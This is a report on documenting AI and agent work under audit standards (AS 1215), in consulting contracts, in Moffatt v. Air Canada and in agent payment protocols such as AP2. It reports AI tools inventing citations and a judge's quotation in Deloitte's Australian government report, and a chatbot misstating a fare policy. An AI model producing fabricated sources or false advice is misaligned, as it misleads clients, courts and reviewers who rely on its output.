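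The Model Rules set no general period for keeping client files, so many firms base their retention periods on the deadlines for lawsuits. In California, a client must usually sue a lawyer within one year of discovering the mistake and no more than four years after it, but these deadlines can be paused, for instance while the lawyer still represents the client in the same matter. In England, the usual limit is six years, but it can extend to 15 for negligence that the client could not have discovered earlier. A firm that keeps its client files for seven years may still lose its agent logs after 180 days.

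## Audit working papers: recording work so that another auditor can follow it

The professional rules for lawyers don't specify how to prove that someone checked a citation. Auditors of US public companies have had a detailed rule on this since 2004, *AS 1215*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created this regulator in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. AS 1215 covers the work of everyone who takes part in an audit, including trainees, outside specialists and other firms. It is probably the most developed rule in any profession on documenting delegated work. It doesn't mention AI, but most of it applies easily to an agent.

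### The experienced-auditor test

Working papers are the records auditors keep of their work. They can be memos, schedules, letters or electronic files. They must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, when and how thoroughly, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. They must also show who did the work, when they finished it, who reviewed it and when.

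The PCAOB's test is whether another auditor could follow the work from the working papers, and it is modelled on the US government's audit standards. The test assumes that this auditor understands auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the papers can skip textbook explanations. But the audit team can't rely on its memory to fill in what the papers leave out. If a firm later finds a gap in its papers, it must show by other persuasive evidence that it did the work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

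The papers must also include any information the auditor identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant issue. For example, a team that concludes a customer will pay its debts must keep any email it found suggesting otherwise, along with the memo supporting its conclusion.

### Closing the file

Auditors must finish their procedures and reviews before they release the audit report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file, which they must keep for seven years from the report's release, or longer if the law requires. After the file closes, nobody may delete anything from it. Auditors can add documents, but each addition must show its date, its preparer's name and the reason for it.

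The PCAOB cut the deadline from 45 days, according to the Federal Register (2024). The new limit applied first to firms that issued audit reports on more than 100 public companies in 2024, for financial years starting on or after December 15, 2024. Other firms follow a year later, so many of them will first have to meet it in early 2027, when they finish their audits of 2026. Further amendments to AS 1215 take effect on December 15, 2026, together with a new standard on firms' quality control, but they don't change these periods.

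The PCAOB has good reason to be strict about late changes to working papers. In December 2016 it fined Deloitte's Brazilian member firm $8 million, its largest penalty at the time. The firm had knowingly issued a false audit report on the 2010 accounts of the airline Gol. The report was false because the audit had not met PCAOB standards. Before PCAOB inspectors reviewed the audit in 2012, senior staff had the working papers altered to hide the problems. Several people then gave false testimony to investigators. The PCAOB also sanctioned 12 of the firm's former partners and staff.

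Eight months before that settlement, the PCAOB's staff issued an alert about auditors who improperly altered their working papers before an inspection or during an investigation, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016). AS 1215 forbids deletion but doesn't require any technology to prevent it, whereas the record rules for brokers set requirements for storage systems. In Brazil, the people behind the changes were senior enough to control the file. If an outside party had held a hash of the closed file from 2011, the inspectors could have used it to detect that the file had been changed.

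### An agent that reads contracts

Suppose an audit team has to check whether a software company with 6,000 sales contracts recorded its revenue in the right year. An agent reads all the contracts and flags 240 with terms that could delay when revenue is recorded, such as a right to a refund. The team examines those 240 and relies on the agent for the other 5,760.

The experienced auditor must be able to tell from the file who did the work. In 2024, some audit firms told the PCAOB's staff that a team member who uses a generative AI tool remains responsible for the results and for documenting the work. They also expected supervisors to review such work as diligently as any other, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *How Auditors Are Currently Using Generative AI* (2024). The file should therefore name the person who ran the agent as well as the agent and its version.

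The file must also identify the documents the team inspected. AS 1215 allows the file to describe a simple selection rule instead of listing each document, such as "all checks over $10,000" from a particular journal. Another auditor could apply that rule years later and get the same checks. "All contracts that the agent flagged as risky" wouldn't reliably identify the same contracts, because the agent may choose differently on a second run and its provider may have withdrawn the model by then. The file must therefore list the 240 contracts and any that the agent failed to open. AS 1215 also calls for copies or extracts of significant contracts.

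The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives an example of a similar tool in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). A language model extracts contract terms that may indicate a risk of misstated revenue and evaluates the ones that need judgement. The software then calculates a risk score for each contract, and auditors test every contract above a set score. The audit file records that the team used AI, why the tool suited this audit, which contracts it selected, which risk signs each one had and what testing followed. The firm keeps everything else centrally. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the guidance explains existing standards and doesn't create new ones.

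### Prompts and traces: working papers or tool internals?

The division between the audit file and central records comes from earlier guidance, the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025). For tools that perform audit procedures, the FRC suggests recording on the file the version of the tool and model, any changes the team made to the tool's settings, and the data or prompts it entered. Central records cover how the firm developed and tested the tool, when it approved and retired each version, and what training it gave staff. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the documentation it can keep centrally.

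Under this approach, a prompt that an auditor writes for one client belongs on that client's file, while a standard prompt from the firm's library can stay in the central records. Similarly, AS 1215 lets firms keep records of matters such as staff training in a central repository, provided the audit file refers to the repository, but anything specific to one audit belongs in that audit's file.

Neither regulator has specifically settled whether the trace of an agent's run is a working paper. By the logic of AS 1215, much of it should be, because the trace of an agent reading a client's contracts is specific to that client's audit. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule supports the same conclusion. It requires auditors to keep records, including electronic ones, that they create, send or receive in connection with an audit and that contain related conclusions, opinions,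 analyses or financial data. An agent's finding that contract 4,112 contains no refund right is an analysis in any ordinary sense.

A firm could reasonably argue that an agent's reasoning trace is preliminary thinking, which it need not keep. When the SEC adopted its rule in 2003, it explained that auditors generally do not have to keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking unless these contain significant information that conflicts with the final conclusions. The argument is much weaker for the agent's result on each contract, because the team relied on those results.

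No regulator has published a list of records for such an agent in a US audit. AS 1215 and the FRC's guidance together support something like this:

| Record | Where to keep it |
|---|---|
| Instructions the audit team wrote | Audit file |
| The firm's standard prompts, with dates of use | Central records, with the version noted on the file |
| List of the 6,000 contracts, including any the agent couldn't read | Audit file |
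| The agent's result for each contract and the clause it relied on | Audit file |
| Questions the agent referred to a person, and the answers | Audit file |
| Results that an auditor changed, with the reason | Audit file |
| Full trace, including any reasoning | Secure storage for seven years, with a link from the file |
| Tests of the agent before release | Central records |

The firm must keep its central records for as long as it keeps the audit files that depend on them. If it retires a prompt in 2027 and deletes it in 2029, a reader of a 2027 audit file will no longer be able to look up the prompt by its version number. Some software deletes its logs after 180 days, so the firm should copy the trace into its own storage before it closes the file.

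When an agent runs the same task more than once, the FRC leaves it to the team's judgement whether to document each run or only the last. In a US audit, if the first run flags a large contract and the second doesn't, the team can't keep only the second run when the flag contradicts its conclusion on a significant issue. The position is less clear if nobody read the trace containing the flag, because AS 1215 refers to information "the auditor has identified". A firm could argue that only its agent had identified the problem, and a claimant's lawyer would reply that the firm chose to have the agent do the auditor's reading.

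### Reviewing thousands of agent decisions

In the FRC's example, the auditor reviews whether the agent's classifications of contracts as a whole fit what she knows about the company, and answers any questions the agent refers to her. Nobody checks the classification of each contract. The firm otherwise relies mainly on tests done before the tool's release, and the FRC describes performance in those tests as "a good proxy" for performance in use.

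That holds only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the tests. A tool that did well on other contracts could still miss refund rights that a company puts in side letters, or in scanned attachments the software reads badly. The FRC partly deals with this by having the firm set criteria for when teams may use the tool and by telling auditors to watch for signs of a wider problem. Auditors could test for missed terms more directly by sampling the contracts the agent did not flag, just as a sample of unflagged documents could test the filter in Equilon.

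Suppose 60 of the 5,760 unflagged contracts are very large. The auditor could read all 60 herself and then 150 of the other 5,700, taking every 38th contract from a random starting point. If she finds no mistakes in the 150, she can be about 95% confident that the agent missed no more than about 110 of the 5,700, provided that errors don't follow the order of the list. If she read 300 and found no mistakes, that limit would fall to about 55. Whether 110 missed contracts would matter depends on how much revenue they could involve, so the auditor should also record her calculation of that amount.

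Under AS 1215, she can describe a sample like this one by giving only the source of the documents, the starting point and the interval. The papers should also show her own conclusion about each contract, preferably reached before she saw the agent's answer, and how she resolved any disagreement. As with the manager's approval of the tax return, her sign-off should identify the exact version of the results she reviewed. A note reading "agent output reviewed, no exceptions" would fail the test, because another auditor couldn't tell what she had opened.

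An auditor who finds a mistake in the sample should correct it and check similar items. If the agent missed a refund right in a side letter, the auditor should look at all the side letters. The FRC's 2025 guidance gives an example involving journals, the entries in a company's books. An AI tool flags some journals because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team finds that the values are correct, so it suspects the similar journals that the tool did not flag. Those journals have the wrong descriptions, although the transactions are genuine. The team finds these errors only because the tool displays its reasons for flagging each journal.

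### How much to explain

The FRC defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions. It does not expect auditors to explain a model's inner workings, and it accepts approximate, after-the-fact explanations of how inputs affect outputs. It also warns that excessive documentation can take time away from work that would improve audit quality more.

The PCAOB has no standard specific to AI. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho called for clear guidance on how firms should validate and document AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). By May 2026, AI was one of the two leading subjects in dozens of public letters about the PCAOB's agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

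PCAOB inspectors already fault firms for poor AI records, according to *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, an article from CalCPA, California's society of accountants. Some firms used AI to find unusual journal entries but didn't document how they calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they evaluated false alarms. These are deficiencies even if the tool's answers were right. The article also reports a PCAOB board member's fear that inspectors might "turn over every rock" in a model's documentation. AI could then cost more to defend than checking a sample by hand, which would give firms a reason to avoid a tool that reads all 6,000 contracts.

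The FRC is right that auditors need not explain how a model works. They have never had to document how a trainee's mind works, and a technical account of a neural network would not help anyone find out why contract 4,112 is missing from the list of 240. But that does not justify keeping fewer records of what the agent did on a particular audit. Those records cost little to keep, and a court deciding whether an audit was negligent will need to know what happened on that audit rather than how well the tool did in tests. The FRC suggests including the agent's reasoning with its output as one way to prevent misunderstandings, but the agent's citation of a clause is better evidence because another auditor can open the clause and read it.

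The FRC's guidance is least convincing on tools that do not perform audit procedures, such as those that write first drafts of working papers. Firms may not have to mention these tools on the audit file if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without knowing about them. Suppose an agent drafts the memo explaining why the company recorded its revenue correctly, and a partner changes two words and signs it. The memo may be clear, but it will look like the partner's own reasoning. If the company later has to correct its accounts, investors will want to know whether the partner formed that judgement or just accepted it. A note that an agent wrote the first draft, with a copy of the draft, would help show which happened.

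## Deloitte's report for the Australian government: AI use in a client contract

Auditors must document their work whether or not a client asks, but most consultants have no such rule, so what a client can find out about their use of AI depends on the contract. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm gave the government a report that cited nonexistent works. Its staff had used AI to finish the footnotes, and the government learned this only after a journalist began asking questions. The AI tools were not agents, but a client would face the same problem with a report that an agent drafted.

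### The commission and the false references

In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software for penalising jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Deloitte had to check whether the software's code matched the law and government policy. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

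On 1 July 2025, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", including broken links in 11 footnotes, according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July. Eight of the links were broken only by a stray space in the web address, so there was little in the list to suggest that some of the cited works did not exist.

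Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media to the errors (Fortune, 2025). On 22 August, the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four sources. One was a 2021 book credited to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that it did not exist. Five days later, the newspaper asked about a quotation attributed to a federal judge. The report placed it in paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, which have no such paragraphs, and misspelled the judge's name.

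Deloitte's explanation changed over the next two months. The correspondence comes from releases by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) and the Department of Finance (2025), and from an apology by Deloitte (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Recipient | Deloitte's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Employment department | A few titles "did not fully match" their sources, and the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list |
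| 2 September | Finance department | AI tools had produced wrong citations, and a review of the output had missed some of them |
| 26 September | Employment department | The summary of a court case also contained errors; no cause given |
| 14 October | Head of the employment department | "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" |

In the September letter to Finance, Deloitte also wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause. Her department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but not for footnotes. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Rishniw demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original price, and Deloitte did so.

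The corrected report, published on 3 October, disclosed only the use of the language model that the department had approved for the code. Deloitte did not list the AI behind the false footnotes among its additions. The department also replaced this version, on 3 February 2026, to make further corrections, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

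### What the client could not find out

Deloitte told Finance that its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, its in-house AI platform, for two tasks at the end of the review. They asked the AI to shorten a summary of a court case. They also gave it a complete list of sources and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations in a set style.

This account doesn't establish whether the Crawford citations were based on a real source. The report cited the nonexistent Crawford book in six places, with six different page ranges. Deloitte replaced all six citations with a single real chapter co-written by Crawford, without page numbers. If that chapter was on the original source list, the AI had garbled a real reference. If it wasn't, someone found it afterwards, and the six statements may never have had a source. The original prompt would settle this because it contained the list.

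It is also unclear who checked the text. Deloitte first wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with its policies, but its chief executive later accepted that the output had not been properly reviewed. Perhaps someone read it without comparing it with the sources. Deloitte did not name the reviewers in either letter or say what they had opened.

A client that hosts its consultant's AI tool can set the logging itself. The department could do this with the AI it had approved, which ran in the department's own account on Microsoft's Azure cloud. But Deloitte hosted MyAssist in a private cloud, so the department had to rely on Deloitte for any record of the prompts entered into it.

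The department may have had a right to inspect Deloitte's review records. Deloitte worked under a standing agreement between the government and its consultants. Under the agreement's template (Department of Finance, 2023), consultants need not hand over internal working papers that the law or professional standards require them to keep, but those papers are "subject to audit". In her September letter, Rishniw asked how Deloitte was verifying the citations for the corrected report, but did not ask for the prompts or for records of the original review.

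She didn't need them to get the refund, because anyone could look up the false references. They would be more useful for testing Deloitte's assurance that the errors had not affected its findings. The best evidence would be dated drafts from before the AI edited the footnotes, which would show whether the findings were already there.

Checking the finished report is a weaker test. Department staff went through it footnote by footnote and marked each reference as accurate or in need of review. They marked two citations of the same paper on Dutch welfare as accurate, although one placed it in a book and the other in a journal, so at least one citation must be wrong.

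### Australia's new clauses on AI

The Australian government already had optional AI clauses for its contracts. According to the Oberon Review, its AI plan for the public service also required management consultants on its standing panel to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. New procurement rules, in force since 17 November 2025, require agencies to consider a supplier's ethical conduct, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026).

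The order form for these consultants now has a section on AI, set out in the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025). An agency must either ban AI for the job or approve a table that lists each AI system, its purpose, the extent of its use, the government data it will handle and the safeguards. The consultant remains "fully responsible for the performance of the Contract" and must check that the AI's output is accurate.

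Under these terms, if the approved table had listed only the code-analysis tool, Deloitte would have breached its contract by using MyAssist on the footnotes. Rishniw could then have relied on the contract as well as on Deloitte's internal policy.

Agencies may hesitate to ban consultants from using AI. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) asks them to consider that a ban could make a project slower and more expensive. A ban is also hard to enforce, because a consultant who breaks it has no reason to keep a log of their AI use.

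### Contract terms on records

Consultants who use AI under the new order form must keep "detailed records of the AI System used", the scope of its use, the data it collected, processed and stored, and the other systems it interacted with. Prompts and outputs probably count as data. But the form doesn't expressly require a record of who ran the AI or who checked its output. A consultant could comply with the clause and still be unable to show that anyone looked for Crawford's book in a library catalogue. An agency could fix this by also requiring approval records that list the sources the reviewer opened.

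The AI section doesn't say how long records must be kept. The law firm Mallesons warns that similar model clauses require suppliers to hand over records only while they are using AI to deliver the services (Mallesons' *The DTA’s Model AI Clauses*). In Deloitte's case, the newspaper's questions came seven weeks after the date of the final report, when such a duty might already have ended. The standing agreement requires consultants to keep their professional indemnity insurance for three years after a contract ends. It would make sense to keep AI records for at least as long, and preferably until the client can no longer sue.

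The consultant "must promptly provide these records to the Agency if asked". It might argue that its prompts are internal working papers, which it normally doesn't have to deliver. The specific clause on AI records would probably prevail, but an agency can remove the doubt by changing the working-papers term in its order, as the user guide allows.

A client that can only request records gets what the supplier chooses to find and hand over, so audit rights matter too. An auditor could check those records against the supplier's own systems for gaps. The government has a separate template for buying AI systems, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. It includes a clause on logging capability, but the clause on auditing the seller's AI records is optional.

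The standing agreement already has useful wording on cooperation after an incident, but it covers only viruses and other harmful code. A consultant that finds such code must notify the government within 24 hours, share what it knows, and "retain evidence and logs regarding the incident". The AI section requires immediate notice only if the consultant discovers that someone used a banned system, such as DeepSeek's products. An agency could extend the harmful-code clause to serious AI errors. Under such a clause, Deloitte would have had to tell the department promptly that AI was involved.

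A consultant can't give a client logs that its AI provider won't supply. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that customers without explicit rights may be unable to get logs, decision traces or the provider's help with an investigation. Providers also commonly cap their liability at the fees paid, which may be far less than a client's loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but buyers of off-the-shelf tools often can't. Under zero data retention, the provider may have few records to supply. A consultant that promises records to a client should therefore capture them on its own systems.

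The AI section doesn't specify what happens if the records are missing. Failing to keep them would be a breach, but the client might struggle to prove that the breach itself caused it any loss. Withholding payment is more practical. The user guide already recommends milestone payments, and a contract could make the last one depend on the consultant delivering its record of checks. It could also treat any citation without such a record as unchecked and require the consultant to check it again at its own expense.

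### Suppliers' objections

Consultants may object that logs would reveal trade secrets, such as prompts they have refined over many projects. This is a reasonable concern for a specialised agent, but much less so for a request to format footnotes. As a compromise, the order form lets an agency agree to treat parts of the consultant's working papers as confidential. The agency could then read the prompts but would not be allowed to pass them to a competitor.

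Protecting other clients' data is a better reason to refuse full access. The standing agreement defines a consultant's proprietary information to include its cost models, its profit margins and information about its other customers. A consultant can avoid much of the problem by keeping a separate workspace and log for each client. If the logs are already mixed, an independent auditor could read them and report only on the relevant job.

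Mallesons points out that suppliers may pass the cost of record-keeping on to the client, and advises agencies to consider how much data the job involves. For Deloitte's footnotes, the record would have been a source list, some prompts and the answers. An agent that searches millions of welfare records would produce a much larger record. In that case, the parties could agree to keep the instructions, results and approvals in full, but only hashes of documents that the agency already stores.

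### Professional liability insurance

Professional liability insurance, which Australians call professional indemnity insurance, pays claims over a firm's bad work. The standing agreement requires consultants to carry at least A$2 million of cover per occurrence and A$10 million in total. The AI section of the order form doesn't require the insurance to cover errors made with AI, but agencies can add insurance requirements.

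In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, Sean Burke, a broker at Jencap, says that most US law firms' insurance policies have no express AI exclusion. Underwriters have indicated that they will cover claims involving AI if the firm used it appropriately. But Burke thinks an insurer might refuse a claim over a brief with six fictitious cases that nobody had properly verified, on the grounds that filing it was not a legal service. This would be a harsh reading, since such policies exist to cover careless work. A record of the firm's checks would help the firm resist that argument.

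Some insurers have written broad AI exclusions. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced one for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. It excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Under that wording, K&L Gates might have had no cover for a claim over the AI research that another firm sent it in *Lacey*. A detailed log could hurt the insured firm, because proof that AI caused an error would also show that the exclusion applied.

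Underwriters appear to ask little about logs. Burke, a broker, suggests that insurance agents prepare law firms for the question "How are you utilizing AI?" at renewal, and calls it "largely a check-the-box inquiry". He advises firms to set rules for using and verifying AI, keep audit trails of AI-generated content and get clients' consent. These are recommendations, not conditions of cover, but he expects firms without documented rules to lose access to the best terms within 12 to 18 months.

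Insurers generally require truthful answers on an application and cooperation after a claim. If a firm has told its insurer that a professional checks all AI output, it may need its logs to prove that the answer was true.

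## Contracts made by software agents: Moffatt v. Air Canada and signed payment mandates

People made the contract between Deloitte and the Australian government, but an agent can also make one itself by placing an order or accepting terms, and its user may later deny having authorised it. Moffatt v. Air Canada, the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its software, concerns a simpler situation in which a chatbot gave a customer wrong advice.

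### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction on November 17, but Air Canada refused.

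In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (Two mistakes in the tribunal's addition made the damages C$20 too low.)

| Question | Moffatt's evidence | Air Canada's evidence | Finding |
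|---|---|---|---|
| What did the chatbot tell Moffatt? | A screenshot, and an email in which the airline admitted "misleading words" | None to the contrary | The advice was wrong |
| Should Moffatt have known better? | Emails showing persistent attempts to get the refund | A screenshot of part of the linked page | No; customers need not check one part of a website against another |
| Did the airline's terms protect it? | None | A description of its terms, but not the text | Not proved |
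| What was the bereavement fare? | An account of a phone call, in which an employee put it at about C$380 each way | A general denial | C$380 each way, before taxes and charges |
| Had Moffatt accepted a C$200 coupon? | A denial | None | No deduction |

The tribunal drew an adverse inference about the fare. Air Canada was in the best position to know what the fare was, so the tribunal assumed the airline would have produced evidence of a different fare if it had any.

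Screenshots are easy to fake, but the airline's email made Moffatt's hard to challenge. The tribunal could also accept evidence that a court would exclude. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the ruling mentions no log of the conversation from the airline. A log would probably have confirmed the screenshot, but it might still have helped the airline if it had shown that Moffatt opened the linked page before booking.

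Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The ruling doesn't bind courts, but California's later ban on the autonomy defence rests on much the same view.

### US law on contracts made by software

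Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act's term "electronic agent" covers any program that can act without a person reviewing each step, so it includes simple ordering software as well as AI.

Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the words of the Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction*. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A firm therefore can't escape an order by showing that nobody there knew about it. The seller must still show that the order was the firm's. Section 9 allows any kind of proof, including evidence that a security procedure, such as a digital signature,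 worked. A seller may need such evidence if the firm blames a hacker.

Section 10 deals with errors. Suppose a bookkeeper orders toner from a supplier's automated website and types 100 instead of 10. She can cancel if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, and if she reports it promptly, returns the toner as instructed and has not benefited from it. The supplier can defeat her claim by showing that a confirmation screen displayed the quantity, so it should keep a record of that screen.

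This rule protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software, but not a firm whose own agent orders 100 cartridges instead of 10. If the firm and its supplier had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the act, enacted in Maine as the Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error*, lets the firm cancel if it followed the procedure and the supplier didn't but would have caught the error by doing so. Otherwise the firm must rely on the general law of mistake, which can release it if the supplier had reason to know of the error.

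Proving what the other side knew is difficult when the other side is also software. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that this breached its contract. Because the program followed fixed rules, most of the judges looked at what its programmer had known, so his reasons for choosing the extreme price were important evidence. This approach would work less well for an AI agent that chose a price nobody had programmed.

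### The UNCITRAL model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. Without one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

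Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose a wholesaler's agent sells 40 laptops worth $1,500 each for $15 each. To show that it could not have expected this, the wholesaler would need the agent's instructions, test results and sales history. A record of earlier pricing errors would hurt its case. The wholesaler could use the price alone to show that the buyer should have known it was a mistake. If the agent had offered a 20% discount instead, the wholesaler would need more evidence, such as a trace showing that the buyer's agent had noticed the price looked wrong. Even then, it isn't clear that the buyer would "know" what its agent had noticed. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to judge a user's state of mind but left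 the matter to the courts.

The model law doesn't require anyone to keep or disclose logs, and article 8 doesn't specify who has the burden of proof. The guide mentions operation logs as useful information, but the commission left disclosure to other laws and to the parties' agreements. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) may soon provide standard wording for those agreements, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved the draft.

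| Fact | Who would want to prove it | Where it matters | Best record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted for the buyer | Seller | Section 9; article 7 | The account, signing key or agreed procedure that links the agent to the buyer |
| The agent exceeded its limits | Buyer | Law of agency and mistake; article 8 | The limits in force at the time, and proof of whether the seller received them |
| The seller knew, or should have known, of the error | Buyer | Law of mistake; article 8 | Messages between the parties, market prices and the seller's trace |
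| A person had no chance to correct an error | The person who made it | Section 10 | The order screens, with their version and time |

Limits on an agent's authority cause the most trouble because a private instruction usually doesn't protect the buyer against a seller who never saw it. If a firm lets its agent order from a supplier, the supplier can generally assume that the agent has authority. The buyer is better protected if it signs the limits and its agent has to show them to the seller before paying.

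### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced such a system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay for. The first version had separate mandates for the buyer's intent, the cart and the payment, as *Agents of Commerce* describes. Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be open, which means it sets limits on a future purchase, or closed, which means it covers one specific purchase.

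AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent buys something while its user is away:

1. The user describes the task. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, listing acceptable products and sellers, and an open Payment Mandate, with limits such as a maximum price.
2. A screen that doesn't rely on a language model shows the user both drafts. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
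3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate. Both contain the hash of the merchant's signed cart, which ties the payment to those goods.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The credential provider must check the payment against the user's limits before it issues a payment token, which the merchant can charge.
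6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks the goods against the user's list, and its payment processor checks the Payment Mandates and takes the money.
7. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the user is present at checkout, she approves the final cart and price herself.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* identifies who may be able to produce the mandates and receipts in a dispute:

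| Record | Who signs or issues it | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on goods and sellers (open Checkout Mandate) | The user, or the agent's provider after she approves | Agent, merchant |
| Limits on payment (open Payment Mandate) | The user, or the agent's provider after she approves | Agent, credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Cart | Merchant | Agent, merchant |
| Payment token | Credential provider | Agent, merchant, payment processor |
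| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Agent, merchant |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Agent, credential provider, card network, payment processor |

To protect privacy, the specification gives the merchant the list of acceptable goods and gives the credential provider the amount and the seller's name but not the goods. The shared hash lets an investigator match the two sets of records. The user isn't among the listed holders, so unless she saves copies, she depends on her agent's provider. The specification has no rules on how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them.

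### A $540 payment with a $500 limit

Suppose a consultant tells her agent to buy a market report for a client and spend no more than $500. The agent buys one priced at $500, and 8% sales tax brings the total to $540.

If everyone followed the specification and the signed limit was $500, the credential provider would have refused to issue a token for $540. The records should therefore reveal which of these things happened:

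- The credential provider failed to check. The open Payment Mandate has a limit of $500, the closed one requests $540, and the receipt confirms payment. The credential provider holds all three records, and so should the agent's provider. This is the consultant's strongest case.
- The agent drafted the wrong limit. If it wrote $550, or left out the optional price limit, and the consultant signed, the payment would pass every check. Only her conversation with the agent would contain the $500 figure. The agent's provider may have it, but AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep it.
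- The consultant was present and approved the final price. The closed mandates would show that she accepted $540, so her earlier instruction would matter much less.

The merchant can show that it sold an approved product at the price it quoted. It can probably also deny having seen the $500 limit, because AP2's standard limits for Checkout Mandates cover only products and sellers. The consultant would then struggle to cancel the sale for mistake or under article 8. Her argument would be stronger if the merchant processed its own payments, as AP2 allows, because it would have received the Payment Mandates too.

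She could try to recover the money from the credential provider or the agent's provider instead, but she would have to prove a loss. She has a report she was willing to pay $500 for, so her loss may be only $40. Card networks' dispute rules might give her a quicker remedy. AP2 supplies evidence for those disputes but leaves the networks to decide who pays.

### Adoption and rival schemes

AP2 launched with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. There is much less evidence of use. In the documentation, purchases that users fully delegate to agents are still "in the near future", and the sample programs only simulate payment companies. AP2 is designed to work with Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for finding and ordering goods. Only 26 sites had adopted that protocol, according to Rijo's *Explaining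 UCP* (2026). Work on the AP2 specification has moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

Rival schemes produce different evidence. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol, whose payment tokens limit which seller can be paid and how much. Visa launched a protocol in October 2025 in which agents sign their requests to merchants. A signed request helps prove which agent placed an order, but not what its user had told it to buy. Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are also developing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

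PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. A firm whose agents buy from many suppliers may therefore have to collect several kinds of record and keep them with its own approvals.

### What a signature leaves open

AP2 lets an agent's provider sign a mandate on the user's behalf, using the provider's own key, after the provider's software records her approval. A merchant may reasonably accept that signature. But if the user sues the provider over what she approved, the signature is weak evidence in the provider's favour.

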